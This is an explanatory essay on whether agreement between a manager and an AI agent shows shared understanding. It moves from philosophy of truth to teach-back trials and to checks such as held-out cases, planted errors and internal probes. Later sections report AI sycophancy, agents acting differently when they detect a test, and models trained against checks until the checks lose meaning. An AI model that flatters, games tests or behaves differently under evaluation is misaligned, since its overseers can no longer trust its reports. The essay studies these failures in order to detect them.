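Suppose the manager reads the agent's query herself and finds that it leaves out refunded orders, as she wanted. She and the agent now count purchases the same way. They run the query, and both conclude that a garden centre in Leeds has bought nothing for two years. They understand each other, but their conclusion is false, because the garden centre orders by telephone every month and a clerk enters those orders in a separate ledger that neither of them has looked at.

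Agreement therefore does not make a statement about a customer's orders true, even if the manager and the agent understand each other well. Still, some philosophers have tied truth closely to agreement, and for some subjects they have a point. If the manager and the agent decide what "inactive" means for this job, nothing beyond their decision could show that they have the meaning wrong.

### Pask's three criteria of truth

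In *Conversation Theory*, Pask distinguishes truth by correspondence, by consensus and by coherence. He calls a statement true by correspondence if a test shows that the stated property or relation holds. He adds that every test takes place in some world, which may be as small as a bench of laboratory equipment. The result is ordinary empirical evidence only if we assume that everyone able to run the test is looking at the same world. Even then, he regards the statement as only conditionally verified, because things change, tests can go wrong, and nobody can fully determine which data are relevant.

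Consensual truth is agreement between observers, who in the simplest case just vote. Pask gives it little weight as a separate criterion. He thinks observers who discuss a matter before agreeing on it are checking whether their statements fit together, which is a test of coherence.

For coherence he relies on a theory that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher published in 1973. It starts from statements that contradict one another and tries to save as much as possible. For example, the office might have four statements on file:

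- $p$: The garden centre placed an order in March.
- $q$: The firm closed the garden centre's account for good in January.
- $r$: Nobody can place an order on a closed account.
- $s$: The garden centre is in Leeds.

Any two of $p$, $q$ and $r$ can be true together, but not all three. The largest consistent sets are therefore $\{p,q,s\}$, $\{p,r,s\}$ and $\{q,r,s\}$. A cautious clerk could accept only what follows from every one of these sets, which is $s$ and the fact that at least two of $p$, $q$ and $r$ are true. If he accepted whatever follows from at least one set, he would have to accept both $p$ and its denial, since $q$ and $r$ together rule $p$ out. Rescher's solution is to prefer some sets to others. If there is an invoice for the March order and the ordering system blocks closed accounts, the clerk will prefer $\{p,r,s\}$ and conclude that the firm never closed the account.

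The preference has to come from outside logic, and Rescher wanted it to aim at truth, regardless of what anyone would like to be true. The statements must also have some claim to count as data. If coherence were the only test, the clerk could have deleted the garden centre, because $\{q,r,s\}$ is as consistent as the set he chose.

### Agreement in statements and agreement in results

Pask uses these criteria to define two kinds of agreement. Two parties have a syntactic agreement if everything they believe at a given moment, taken together, is coherent. They have a semantic agreement if each builds a model with the same equipment and they accept that the results are the same, within a tolerance. A topic has the same meaning for both parties only if they have both kinds of agreement.

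The manager and the agent reached only syntactic agreement when they settled on "no activity for two years". Their statements were consistent, but her procedure would have picked out different customers from the agent's. Conversely, two colleagues might write queries that return the same list of customers while disagreeing about whether the law obliges the firm to delete them.

Pask concedes that participants who agree in these ways can agree on "irrational, or empirically refuted, propositions". Suppose two people each build a mechanical planetarium with the Earth at the centre, in which Mars travels on a small circle whose centre travels round the Earth. Both machines run and show Mars in the same places, and the builders' beliefs do not contradict each other. The builders meet Pask's conditions, although Mars does not go round the Earth. Pask also acknowledges that if a teacher's theory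 is false, a learner's "correct" model is correct only with respect to that theory.

Pask thought such an agreement had some value because the builders have done more than assent to the same sentence. Each has made a machine that works in some world, "perhaps a very bizarre world", and they have compared what the machines do. Pask says that a topic a learner has explained in this way has a weak form of correspondence truth. Its value depends on the apparatus. A real circuit would show that a learner is wrong to expect a larger capacitor to raise the frequency, but a simulation would not if its programmer had made the same mistake.

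Coherence without such a test is much weaker evidence of truth. Pask warns that a system of beliefs that is only coherent may be "nothing but a dreamer", or may repeat circular definitions from an internal dictionary that defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large". An AI that only exchanges sentences with the manager could have this problem. The risk is lower for an agent that runs a query, since the result can contradict what both of them expected, but only about orders that somebody has entered in the database.

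### Knowledge as a key that fits

Ernst von Glasersfeld, in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism* (1984), abandons the idea of correspondence and argues that knowledge only has to fit reality, as a key fits a lock. Keys of different shapes can open the same door, so a key that works does not reveal what the lock looks like inside. He contrasts this with the usual view that knowledge should match reality, as new paint should match the colour already on the wall. On his account, knowledge is whatever proves viable, meaning that it helps us achieve our goals in the world as we experience it. For example, the picture of the stars on a sphere around the Earth is viable for navigators, who still use it to find their position.

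He supports this with an old sceptical argument. An apple seems smooth, sweet and yellow to us, but to find out whether it really has those properties, we would have to compare our perception with the apple as it is before anyone perceives it. We can't do that, because we can only compare one perception with another.

Under this theory, agreement does not guarantee truth. When two people describe an object in the same way, they tend to assume that they have the same object in mind. Von Glasersfeld (2001), in *The Radical Constructivist View of Science*, calls this an illusion. In his view, such agreement shows only "a relative compatibility of concepts" in the situations where people have compared how they use the words. Similarly, in the counting argument about customers, agreement on some kinds of case left the others open. The philosopher Edmond Wright takes from von Glasersfeld the idea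 that people work together with viable constructs until discrepancies appear. The belief that the garden centre was inactive would have been viable in this sense until the centre rang to ask why its account had disappeared.

### Boghossian's objections and the replies

Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, made a realist case against constructivism in his book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). Much of the book is about relativism, but he also attacks the claim that people construct the facts themselves, which goes further than von Glasersfeld's theory. In his TLS article *What is social construction?* (2001), he wrote that a socially constructed thing could not have existed unless we had built it, and that we need not have built it, at least in its present form. This is plainly true of banknotes, but he denies that it is true of mountains.

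According to *Review of Paul Boghossian's "Fear of Knowledge"*, constructivists about facts imagine that our concepts cut up the world as cookie cutters cut dough. Boghossian answers that there must then be some dough to cut, meaning facts that do not depend on our descriptions.

One is causation, because some things existed before there were people to construct them. *Fear of Knowledge* (2009), a post on the blog kitchen table math, reproduces his example. Scientists who examined the mummy of the pharaoh Ramses II concluded that he had probably died of tuberculosis. The sociologist Bruno Latour objected that Ramses could not have died of a bacillus that Robert Koch discovered in 1882, since before Koch it "had no real existence". But if the bacillus killed Ramses, it existed some three thousand years before anybody agreed that it did. Likewise, the garden centre's March order existed before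 the manager and the agent discussed it.

Boghossian also argues that some concepts are meant to pick out things independent of us. Someone who thinks mountains came into being when people began to describe them has misunderstood the word "mountain".

Boghossian's remaining objection is that if each community constructed its own facts, contradictory accounts could both be true. For example, archaeologists hold that the first Americans came across the Bering Strait, while some Native American traditions hold that they came out of the earth. A relativist can try to remove the contradiction by putting "according to our theory" in front of each claim. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees with Boghossian that this fails, and points out that the relativist has to add the phrase to every claim, presumably including the claim that he has added it. The relativist must then either go on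 adding it forever or admit that at least one fact is not relative to a theory.

Von Glasersfeld has a good reply to the example of Ramses. He insists that his constructivism is a theory of knowing and not of being, and that it denies only that we can rationally know a reality beyond our experience. The Constructivist Psychology Network's *Radical Constructivism* describes the theory as making no statement about an outside reality, including whether it exists. A radical constructivist need not hold that Koch brought the bacillus into existence, and can regard tuberculosis as a viable explanation of what scientists found in the mummy.

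However, von Glasersfeld does make statements about reality. He writes that it limits what is possible and destroys whatever is not fit to live, and that the "real" world shows itself only where our constructions break down. If a key fails to open a lock, that seems to be a fact about the key and the lock. He answers that we can describe the failure only in the concepts we used to build the thing that failed. He compares us to a bricklayer who finds that every window needs an arch above it and takes this for a law of the world, when it is a law of building with bricks. The comparison is a fair warning, but a description in our own concepts can still be correct. Suchting (1992), in *Constructivism Deconstructed*, criticised von Glasersfeld more harshly, finding most of his basic concepts very obscure and very little argument for them.

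Esmkhani (2024) offers a different defense in *The strengths of social constructivism*, objecting that Boghossian mostly attacks relativism, while the core of social constructivism is the claim that knowledge depends on society. The two claims do differ, because even if all societies arrived at the same physics, it would still be a product of social rules and institutions. Boghossian (2012), in *Reply to Amini and Caldwell*, had already rejected their charge that he misunderstood how relativism and constructivism are related.

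Boghossian distinguishes constructivism about all facts from a milder version, which a speaker took up at the Collège de France's symposium *Rationality, truth and democracy*. In the milder version, only facts about what counts as a justified belief depend on society. Whether or not that is right in general, something like it holds in the office. The manager can decide how many mistakes she will tolerate, and so what counts as good enough evidence that the agent understands her, but her decision doesn't change how many mistakes the agent makes.

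### Agreement under ideal conditions

Richard Rorty, as Esmkhani describes him, would replace objective truth with "intersubjective agreement" as the goal of inquiry, and explains rationality by the practices of one's own community. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also tied truth to agreement, but only to agreement that could be reached under ideal conditions. In a 1973 essay on theories of truth, he argued that when we call a statement true, we claim that everyone who might join the discussion could come to agree with it under those conditions. Anyone may take part, everyone has the same chance to make and question claims, the participants are sincere, and only the better argument sways them.

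This view handles the garden centre case well. Habermas would not have counted the agreement between the manager and the agent, because nobody asked the clerk who keeps the telephone ledger, and he would have objected at once. Approval training violates another of Habermas's conditions by making an AI's assent depend partly on something other than arguments.

Even an ideal discussion may lack the necessary evidence. Suppose the clerk forgot to write down one of the garden centre's calls, and no other trace of it remains. The garden centre may well have ordered 40 flowerpots that day, but even the most open and patient discussion could not bring everyone to agree that it did. Habermas could add that ideal participants have all the relevant evidence and make no mistakes. They would then agree on the truth, but only because knowing the truth would be a condition of taking part.

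Rescher, whose work on coherence Pask had used, argued against the demand for agreement in *Pluralism* (1993). People have different experiences and evidence, and they weigh that evidence by different standards, so they can reason well and still reach different conclusions. For example, two doctors who have treated different patients might disagree about a drug, and each might be right to hold the view that his own cases support. If they had to agree, at least one would have to set aside some of what he has seen. In practice, people can also agree because they share a mistake. The perfect agreement of ideal inquirers is out of reach, so it cannot serve as a test.

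Rescher also thinks people can work together without agreeing, since they can tolerate their differences. The manager could let the agent carry out an instruction and record that it disagrees with her reasons. If she required it to agree first, she would lose its objections, which are the most informative replies she gets from an assistant that agrees too readily.

In *Truth and Justification* (1999), Habermas no longer explained the truth of statements about the world by ideal agreement, because a statement can be false however well it is justified. He kept a similar account for moral norms, which he thought are right if everyone affected could accept them in an ideal discussion.

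### Agreement in language and agreement in opinion

In section 241 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic asks Ludwig Wittgenstein whether he means that human agreement decides what is true or false. Wittgenstein answers that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He describes this as an agreement not in opinions but in "form of life", by which he means shared ways of acting and responding.

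In section 242, Wittgenstein adds that people who want to communicate must agree in their judgements as well as their definitions. His example is measurement. If everyone described the use of a ruler in the same way, but their results for the same table ranged from one metre to seven, we would hardly say that they were measuring it. Measuring requires some constancy in the results. Once that constancy exists, however, the length of a particular table doesn't depend on what people agree it is, and everyone in the room might have misread the ruler.

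Esmkhani draws on Wittgenstein to argue that meaning is social. A person who followed a rule in private would have no way to tell what is correct from what merely seems correct to him, so rules need a community whose members correct one another. Esmkhani accuses Boghossian of assuming the opposite view of meaning instead of arguing for it. But even if a community settles what "bought" means, and therefore what someone claims when he says that the garden centre bought something in March, whether the claim is true still depends on what happened in March.

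The distinction also suggests how to tell what kind of disagreement two parties have. Suppose the manager calls the garden centre active and the agent calls it inactive. If the disagreement ends when they open the telephone ledger, they had different opinions about the facts. If they both know about every order, login and phone call and still disagree, they are using "active" differently.

### What the agreement is about

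When the manager approved deleting inactive customers, her approval involved a definition of "inactive", a wish to have certain records deleted, and a belief about which customers had stopped buying. Agreement settles each of these to a different extent.

The manager and the agent can settle the definition of "purchase" by agreeing on it. If they agree that refunded orders don't count as purchases for this job, their definition may be inconvenient or differ from the one the accounts department uses, but it can't be false. The same words can also state a fact, though. When the manager says "Refunded orders don't count as purchases, do they?", she might be deciding how to use the word or asking what the existing query does. The agent's "Exactly" completes the agreement if she is deciding, but it may be false if she is asking. In an ordinary chat, she might not notice which she was doing.

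She has an authority about what she wants that the agent lacks, because she decides what happens to the records and normally knows her own wishes best. But she can still get them wrong. Suppose the agent asks, "Would you like a clean database, with the old customers permanently removed?" and she says yes. In December she decides to invite former customers back, and realises that she had wanted them out of her daily lists but not deleted. The agent's question was leading, because it offered only one option and described it in attractive words, and she hadn't thought about December when she answered.

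People can be unaware of what they chose. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. In some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the face they had rejected. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps, and when they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The manager presumably has firmer views about her customers than people have about two strangers' faces. Still, if people can sincerely explain a preference they never expressed, her reasons for wanting the records deleted don't prove that she wants them deleted.

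Agreeing on a factual claim does not make it true. The garden centre ordered in March, and that would still be true if the manager, the agent and everyone else in the firm agreed that it had not.

Agreement about a fact can still be evidence for it if the parties checked it separately. Suppose two clerks each look up whether a customer has bought anything, and each gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. One clerk's answer has a likelihood ratio of $0.9/0.1 = 9$. If their mistakes are independent, two matching answers have a ratio of $9 \times 9 = 81$. But if the second clerk copies the first, the ratio stays at 9. The manager and the agent were closer to the second case, because both relied on one database. It left out telephone orders, so both were bound to miss them.

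## What further checks would make teachback count as evidence?

Two clerks who look up a customer separately give better evidence than one, because a mistake by either would probably show up as a difference. Similarly, a check on shared understanding should be likely to give a different result if the two parties mean different things. The agent's restatement of "inactive customers" did not meet this standard. The manager has better checks available, though each misses some kinds of misunderstanding.

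### What hospitals learned from teach-back

Many medical trials have tested an everyday version of teachback, in which a nurse explains a treatment, asks the patient to explain it back in his own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. Most of the research measures whether this helps patients remember the explanation. For certifying understanding, it matters more whether patients who explain the treatment correctly then follow it correctly.

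Teach-back seems to help people remember. The systematic review *Teach-back* found a benefit in 95 per cent of studies, though most measured learning immediately afterwards. Rosa, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, reviewed 18 studies and found the most consistent gains in knowledge, self-care and adherence to treatment. In a study of heart failure patients, *The Effect of the Teach-Back Method on Knowledge, Performance, Readmission*, the gains lasted up to three months. However, a small study of stroke patients, *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, found that patients who had teach-back felt they understood their medication better a week later, but they knew no more about changes to it than other patients did and were no better at taking it.

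There is much less evidence on whether a correct answer predicts anything. The most useful figures come from *Inpatient Education of Heart Failure Patients* (White, 2011), which followed 276 patients with an average age of 80. After a teaching session, nurses asked each patient four questions, such as what their water pill was called and how much weight gain they should report to their doctor. Patients passed if they answered at least three correctly.

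| | Back in hospital within 30 days | Not back within 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 34 | 199 | 233 |
| Failed | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Total | 41 | 235 | 276 |

Of the patients who stayed out of hospital, 84.7 per cent had passed, compared with 82.9 per cent of those who came back. The likelihood ratio of a pass, as evidence that a patient will stay out, is therefore $0.847/0.829$, or about 1.02, which gives a doctor almost no reason to change a forecast after learning that a patient passed.

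This result is somewhat weaker evidence against teachback than it seems. Older people return to hospital for many reasons, and only nine of the 276 patients came back because of heart failure. The nurses also kept teaching patients who had answered wrongly until they understood, which may have narrowed the gap between them and those who had answered correctly. But the questions mostly tested facts, and a patient can know how much weight gain to report without weighing themselves.

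People can also keep doing what they were taught without being able to recall the facts behind it. One study in the review by Rosa and colleagues taught people to check their own pulse for an irregular heartbeat. Three weeks later, 94.7 per cent were still checking it every day, but only 44.7 per cent could name a symptom of the condition, so more than half would have failed a spoken test that asked for one.

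The clearest benefit for behaviour comes from trials with parents and other carers of sick children. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants and found that carers improved most consistently at giving the right dose of medicine. Some of these trials used "Show-Back", in which the carer demonstrates the task as well as describing it, which is close to Pask's demand for a working model. The trials also gave carers simpler instructions, pictures or a standard syringe, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the demonstration.

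### Cases that nobody has discussed

The most direct check on the deletion job is to compare how the manager and the agent sort customers they haven't talked about. She draws a sample of records from the database and marks each one "delete" or "keep". The agent sorts the same records with the query it intends to run. Neither sees the other's answers until both have finished, because the agent might copy hers, and a plausible answer from the agent might change her mind.

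Suppose they do this with 100 held-out cases and get these results:

| | Agent: delete | Agent: keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: delete | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Manager: keep | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases out of 100. That sounds respectable, but each of them marks 80 per cent of the records for deletion, so they would agree often even if they sorted at random. By chance alone, both would say "delete" on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64$ per cent of records and "keep" on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$ per cent, which makes 68 per cent in all. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

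$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375.$$

A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the pair are only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The rate of disagreement is highest among the records she wants to keep, half of which the agent would delete.

Kappa corrects for agreement by luck, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. Over the firm's 10,000 customers, kappa between her reading of "inactive" and the agent's is about 0.90. Most people would call that excellent, but the agent would still have deleted 200 customers who buy from the firm. She needs to look at the individual mismatches as well as kappa.

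#### How many cases are enough?

If the manager and the agent disagree on a proportion $d$ of all records, the probability that $n$ random records show no mismatch is $(1-d)^n$. She wants this to be below 5 per cent for any $d$ of 0.05 or more, so she needs

$$0.95^n < 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

If 59 random cases produce no mismatch, she can be 95 per cent confident that the two of them disagree on fewer than 5 per cent of records. To lower the limit to 1 per cent she needs 299 cases without a mismatch, and to lower it to 0.1 per cent she needs 2,995. To allow for one mismatch and still claim the 5 per cent limit, she has to plan for 93 cases from the start.

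A run of 59 records without a disagreement is much better evidence than a "yes". Such a run is certain if the two never disagree and has a probability of 0.0485 if they disagree on one record in 20, so the likelihood ratio is about 20.6. If those were the only two possibilities, the run would raise her confidence from 0.6 to 0.97, whereas the approval-trained agent's "exactly" barely raised it.

Random sampling often misses rare cases, though. The customers who buy but never log in make up 2 per cent of the database, and a random sample of 59 has a 30 per cent chance of including none of them. If the firm must keep ten customers' records because they are in a legal dispute with it, the sample has about a 94 per cent chance of missing all ten. She should therefore also pick a few cases of each unusual kind she can think of. She has to count these separately, because a sample deliberately weighted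 towards difficult cases can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

When the sample reveals a mismatch, she and the agent can discuss it and correct the rule. They then need new cases, because they have already discussed the old ones.

This check also can't detect a mistake both parties share, such as overlooking the garden centre's telephone orders. She can reduce this risk by judging her sample from invoices.

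### Planted errors

Held-out cases show whether two parties sort records the same way today. The manager will also want to know how far to trust the agent's "yes" next time, when she doesn't have half an hour to check. She can estimate how often it says "yes" when the answer is no by telling it things about its work that she knows are false and counting how often it agrees.

She first has to know what the query does, perhaps by having a programmer read it to her. She can then say, "So this keeps anyone who has logged in recently, right?" when the query looks only at purchases. She mixes these planted errors with true restatements, because an agent that objected to everything would also catch every error. Suppose the agent accepts 19 of 20 true restatements and 6 of 20 false ones. Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of $0.95/0.30$, or about 3.2, which would raise confidence in a restatement from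 0.6 to 0.83.

Twenty errors give only a rough estimate. With 6 of the 20 accepted, the true acceptance rate could reasonably be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent, so the ratio could be below 2 or nearly 8. Even if the agent caught all 20, she could claim only that it accepts fewer than about 14 per cent of errors.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested a model on questions that people commonly get wrong, such as what lies underneath Denver airport, with users tentatively suggesting answers. The model agreed with misinformation from the user in 49.8 per cent of its replies. Those errors concerned general knowledge, however, and a model might do better or worse when someone misdescribes the model's own query.

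The errors should be subtle ones that colleagues actually make, like confusing purchases with logins. If the manager says that the query deletes customers whose names begin with B, the agent will probably object, and she will learn nothing about subtler confusions. The errors should also concern matters that the agent couldn't settle from the conversation alone, since even the Alignment Research Center's "human simulator" would catch errors that the conversation reveals.

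The manager should plant the errors in a copy of the conversation, because the agent may otherwise take one as a new instruction. An agent, or a colleague acting for it, could also test the manager by showing her a faulty summary to find out whether she reads summaries before she approves them. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment often accepted faulty recommendations, so her "yes" may need testing as much as the agent's.

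Planted errors only test how the agent reacts to misunderstandings that somebody has already thought of, and a good score doesn't show that the current query is right.

### A trial run, and guessing each other's decisions

Sorting a sample tests the rule for "inactive", but the manager and the agent could also differ about "delete", or about which database the job covers. She can check by having the agent do the whole job on a copy of the data first. If it removes invoices along with customer records, or starts on the other branch's database, she will see the mistake before it affects the firm's real data.

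Often the best check on a concept is another record that the right answer has to fit. Suppose a trial run yields a list of 4,200 names, which she won't read in full. She can have someone compare it with the past two years' invoices. Any name that appears on both is a mistake, and the comparison covers every record instead of a sample. It would also find the garden centre, if the clerk's telephone orders lead to invoices.

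The copy has to resemble the live system. If it is a week old or has fewer permissions, the agent may do something on the live system that it never did in the trial. A trial also tests only the cases that exist now. Customers who join next month may include a kind that the rule doesn't cover.

The manager and the agent can also test whether each knows how the other will decide, which neither sorting nor a trial run shows. For each new record, the manager predicts the agent's decision and the agent predicts hers. This is useful for work that will last months, because a manager who knows where the agent differs from her can watch those cases.

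In the table of 100 cases, she could predict the agent correctly 80 times without knowing anything about it, just by assuming that it will do as she would. She would be wrong on all 20 disputed records, so only those test whether she understands its concept. People do tend to assume agreement, as the participants in Marti and colleagues' study did.

Mutual prediction can also succeed without shared understanding. She might correctly predict that the agent will delete telephone customers even though she doesn't want it to.

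### Handing the paraphrase to a stranger

The manager approved "customers with no activity for two years" because she already knew what she meant. She could give the sentence to three colleagues who haven't seen the conversation and ask each to use it to sort 20 customer records, including some telephone buyers and some people who only download invoices. If the colleague from accounts goes by purchases and the one who runs the website goes by logins, the sentence is ambiguous, though she still won't know which reading the agent uses.

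Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran a version of this check on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google language model. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added an invented word and adjusted only its numbers until "Give me a [new word] answer" reliably produced a certain kind of reply, such as a single sentence or a piece of flattery. They then asked the model what the word meant, without ever having given it a definition.

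A model could easily make up an answer to that question, so Hewitt and colleagues tested the answers with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the invented word in the prompt with the model's description and measured how much of the trained behaviour returned. On this scale, 0 per cent is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour in the training examples. Over seven concepts, the invented words averaged 92 per cent and the written descriptions 83 per cent. Single synonyms did far worse, averaging 25 per cent for the first one the model offered and 39 per cent for the best one.

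A longer description often conveyed most of the concept, but not always. One invented word made the model use "like" very often, and its description reproduced only 32 per cent of that effect. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also helped by writing each description from Gemma's answers to a dozen questions.

The score can also be too high, because a description can reproduce the measured result through a different concept. The description of the word that produced incorrect answers scored 127 per cent, more than the training examples themselves. It consisted of instructions to reply with random words, break off mid-answer or refuse to engage. Those instructions certainly produce bad answers, but a person asked for "a wrong answer" would more likely give a confident, well-formed, false one.

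When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the suggestion had looked like a mistake. The word also reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models consistently but don't have that meaning for people.

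If the manager gave the agent's paraphrase to a second AI and it sorted the customers just as the agent did, the two AIs might share a reading that no person would have. Similarly, in the tangram game, two copies of GPT-5 did very well together but poorly with people. Trying a sentence on a fresh model is an easy way to find out whether it contains enough information for a machine, but only a fresh person can show whether it means the same to people. Even then, the agent's query may not do what its paraphrase says, however clear the paraphrase is.

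### Teaching a concept and testing its use

Some concepts are hard to put into words. An experienced manager may recognise when a customer is losing interest but be unable to state the rule, and a model trained on millions of examples may use distinctions that have no name. In such cases one party can teach the concept by example, and the test is whether the other can apply it correctly to new examples.

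Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. The researchers looked for concepts in its internal calculations by comparing the line of play it preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered. If $z_t^{+}$ stands for the program's internal state at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ for its state in an inferior one, they searched for a list of weights $v$ that solves

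$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the inferior one throughout, and minimizing keeps the number of ingredients small. Each $v$ is a candidate concept, and other positions that satisfy the same condition serve as examples of it.

The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained this student on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a stronger player might help. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Examples of the remaining concepts taught the student considerably more than random positions did. A further test removed concepts that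 human games already contained.

They then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
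| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. With only about four puzzles per concept before and after the teaching, one lucky guess changes a concept's result noticeably. The grandmasters may also have learned more generally that the odd-looking move is often right in this experiment. A control with random positions, like the one used for the student program, would have shown how much of the gain this explains, but no grandmaster had one. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

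The grandmasters in the experiment came closer to AlphaZero's decisions without agreeing on any sentence, whereas the manager and the agent in the office chat agreed on a sentence without comparing any decisions. The researchers admit that their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete.

The manager can use the same method to learn what the agent means. She sorts 20 records as she thinks the agent would, studies 20 others that it has already sorted, and then tries 20 new ones. If she improves from 14 right to 19, she has learned something about its rule from the examples, and she will probably have noticed that logins matter. This is a good way to discover a rule that the agent can't state correctly or has stated vaguely. It works only for the kinds of customer that the examples include, and once she knows the agent's concept, she still has to decide whether she wants it.

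### Looking inside the model

All these checks judge the agent by what it does. An engineer with access to the model's internal calculations might be able to investigate why the agent agreed. When an agent says "Exactly, they don't" about refunds, it may be confirming something it has worked out, or it may be agreeing because the manager seems to expect it. The model's internal states might differ between these two cases even though the words are the same.

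Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for this difference in several openly available models. They used simple questions that the model could answer correctly on its own, such as 18 minus 12, and had users claim either the right answer or a wrong one. If the model repeated a correct claim, they labelled this genuine agreement, and if it repeated a false one, sycophantic agreement. A model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers $h$. At each layer the researchers took the average of $h$ over examples of one behaviour and subtracted the average over all other examples:

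$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{behaviour}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}.$$

To score a new reply, they multiplied its $h$ by $w$ and added up the products.

In the early layers of the main model, Qwen3-30B, genuine and sycophantic agreement looked almost identical, and those layers seemed to encode only whether the model was agreeing. In layers 20 to 30, the two kinds differed enough that scores would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, more than 97 per cent of the time. If the scores of both kinds followed normal curves of equal width, a cut-off could catch about 91 per cent of sycophantic agreements while wrongly flagging 9 per cent of genuine ones. A genuine "yes" would then be about 10 times as likely to pass as a sycophantic one.

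The researchers also added the direction for sycophantic agreement to the model's calculations. This changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the other behaviours they tracked changed by about one point. The model therefore seems to use the distinction when it composes a reply. The effects were weaker on more realistic questions but pointed the same way.

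Whether this would help the manager depends on the kind of mistake. The method needs examples with known right answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions the model knew the answer to. Their two categories therefore differ both in whether the claim is true and in how the model came to accept it, and they leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty more broadly. If the agent knows that its query counts refunds and agrees anyway, the scores might reveal it. If the agent has misread its own query, or takes "refunded" to mean only fully refunded orders, its agreement would be sincere, and an inspector would presumably find nothing wrong.

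Most companies use models through a service that gives them only the replies, so they would need the model's developer to run this check.

### What weakens a good check

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Twenty questions in a row about one query could reveal the test, as could a customer called Test Customer 4. Suppose the agent accepts 95 per cent of true restatements in both tests and everyday use, but accepts 10 per cent of planted errors when the situation looks like a test and 50 per cent in everyday use. The manager will then calculate a likelihood ratio of 9.5 for a "yes", when the ratio in everyday use is 1.9. She can make this less likely by using copies of real records and spreading planted errors through normal work, but she can't rule it out. A trial run on a copy has the same weakness if the agent can recognise the copy.

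Training against a check also makes it less informative, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for passing simple programming tests. The same could happen to the internal scores. If a developer trained a model until its replies no longer scored as sycophantic, the model might have become candid, or it might have come to represent sycophancy in a way the score doesn't capture. A developer who wants to keep a check as evidence has to train the model on something else instead.

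Medical teach-back has a mild form of this problem. The nurse corrects the patient and asks again until the answer is right. This is good teaching, but because everyone eventually passes, the final answer doesn't distinguish patients who understood from those who learned what to say. White describes a study in which research volunteers explained the consent information correctly on the first attempt between 57 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the item. After more explanation, all of them got it right. Only the first attempts show how well the original explanation worked. If the manager corrects the agent's restatement until she likes it, she should give little weight to the version she finally accepts.

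Teachback also takes time. The teaching sessions in White's study averaged 34 minutes. The *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* found that teach-back improved patients' comprehension and recall but made them less satisfied, and in one study patients thought it condescending. People who know they ought to check also overestimate how often they do. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study in which junior doctors believed they used teach-back 60 per cent of the time but actually used it 2.5 per cent of the time, rising to 53 per cent after training. An AI won't feel patronised, but the manager's patience is limited. At 30 seconds a record, she needs half an hour to judge 59 cases and two and a half hours to judge 299.

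### A protocol that fits the stakes

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a misunderstanding would do and whether anyone could undo it. Two and a half hours is too long to spend checking how an assistant sorts an inbox. The figures below are a reasonable starting point, but another firm might set them differently.

| If the agent has misunderstood | Example | Checks before it starts |
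|---|---|---|
| Someone can put it right in minutes | Putting urgent messages first | Look at the first ten results |
| It costs money or goodwill, but the firm can recover | Sending inactive customers a "we miss you" offer | Sort a few cases of each unusual kind; judge 59 random cases separately; read the mismatches |
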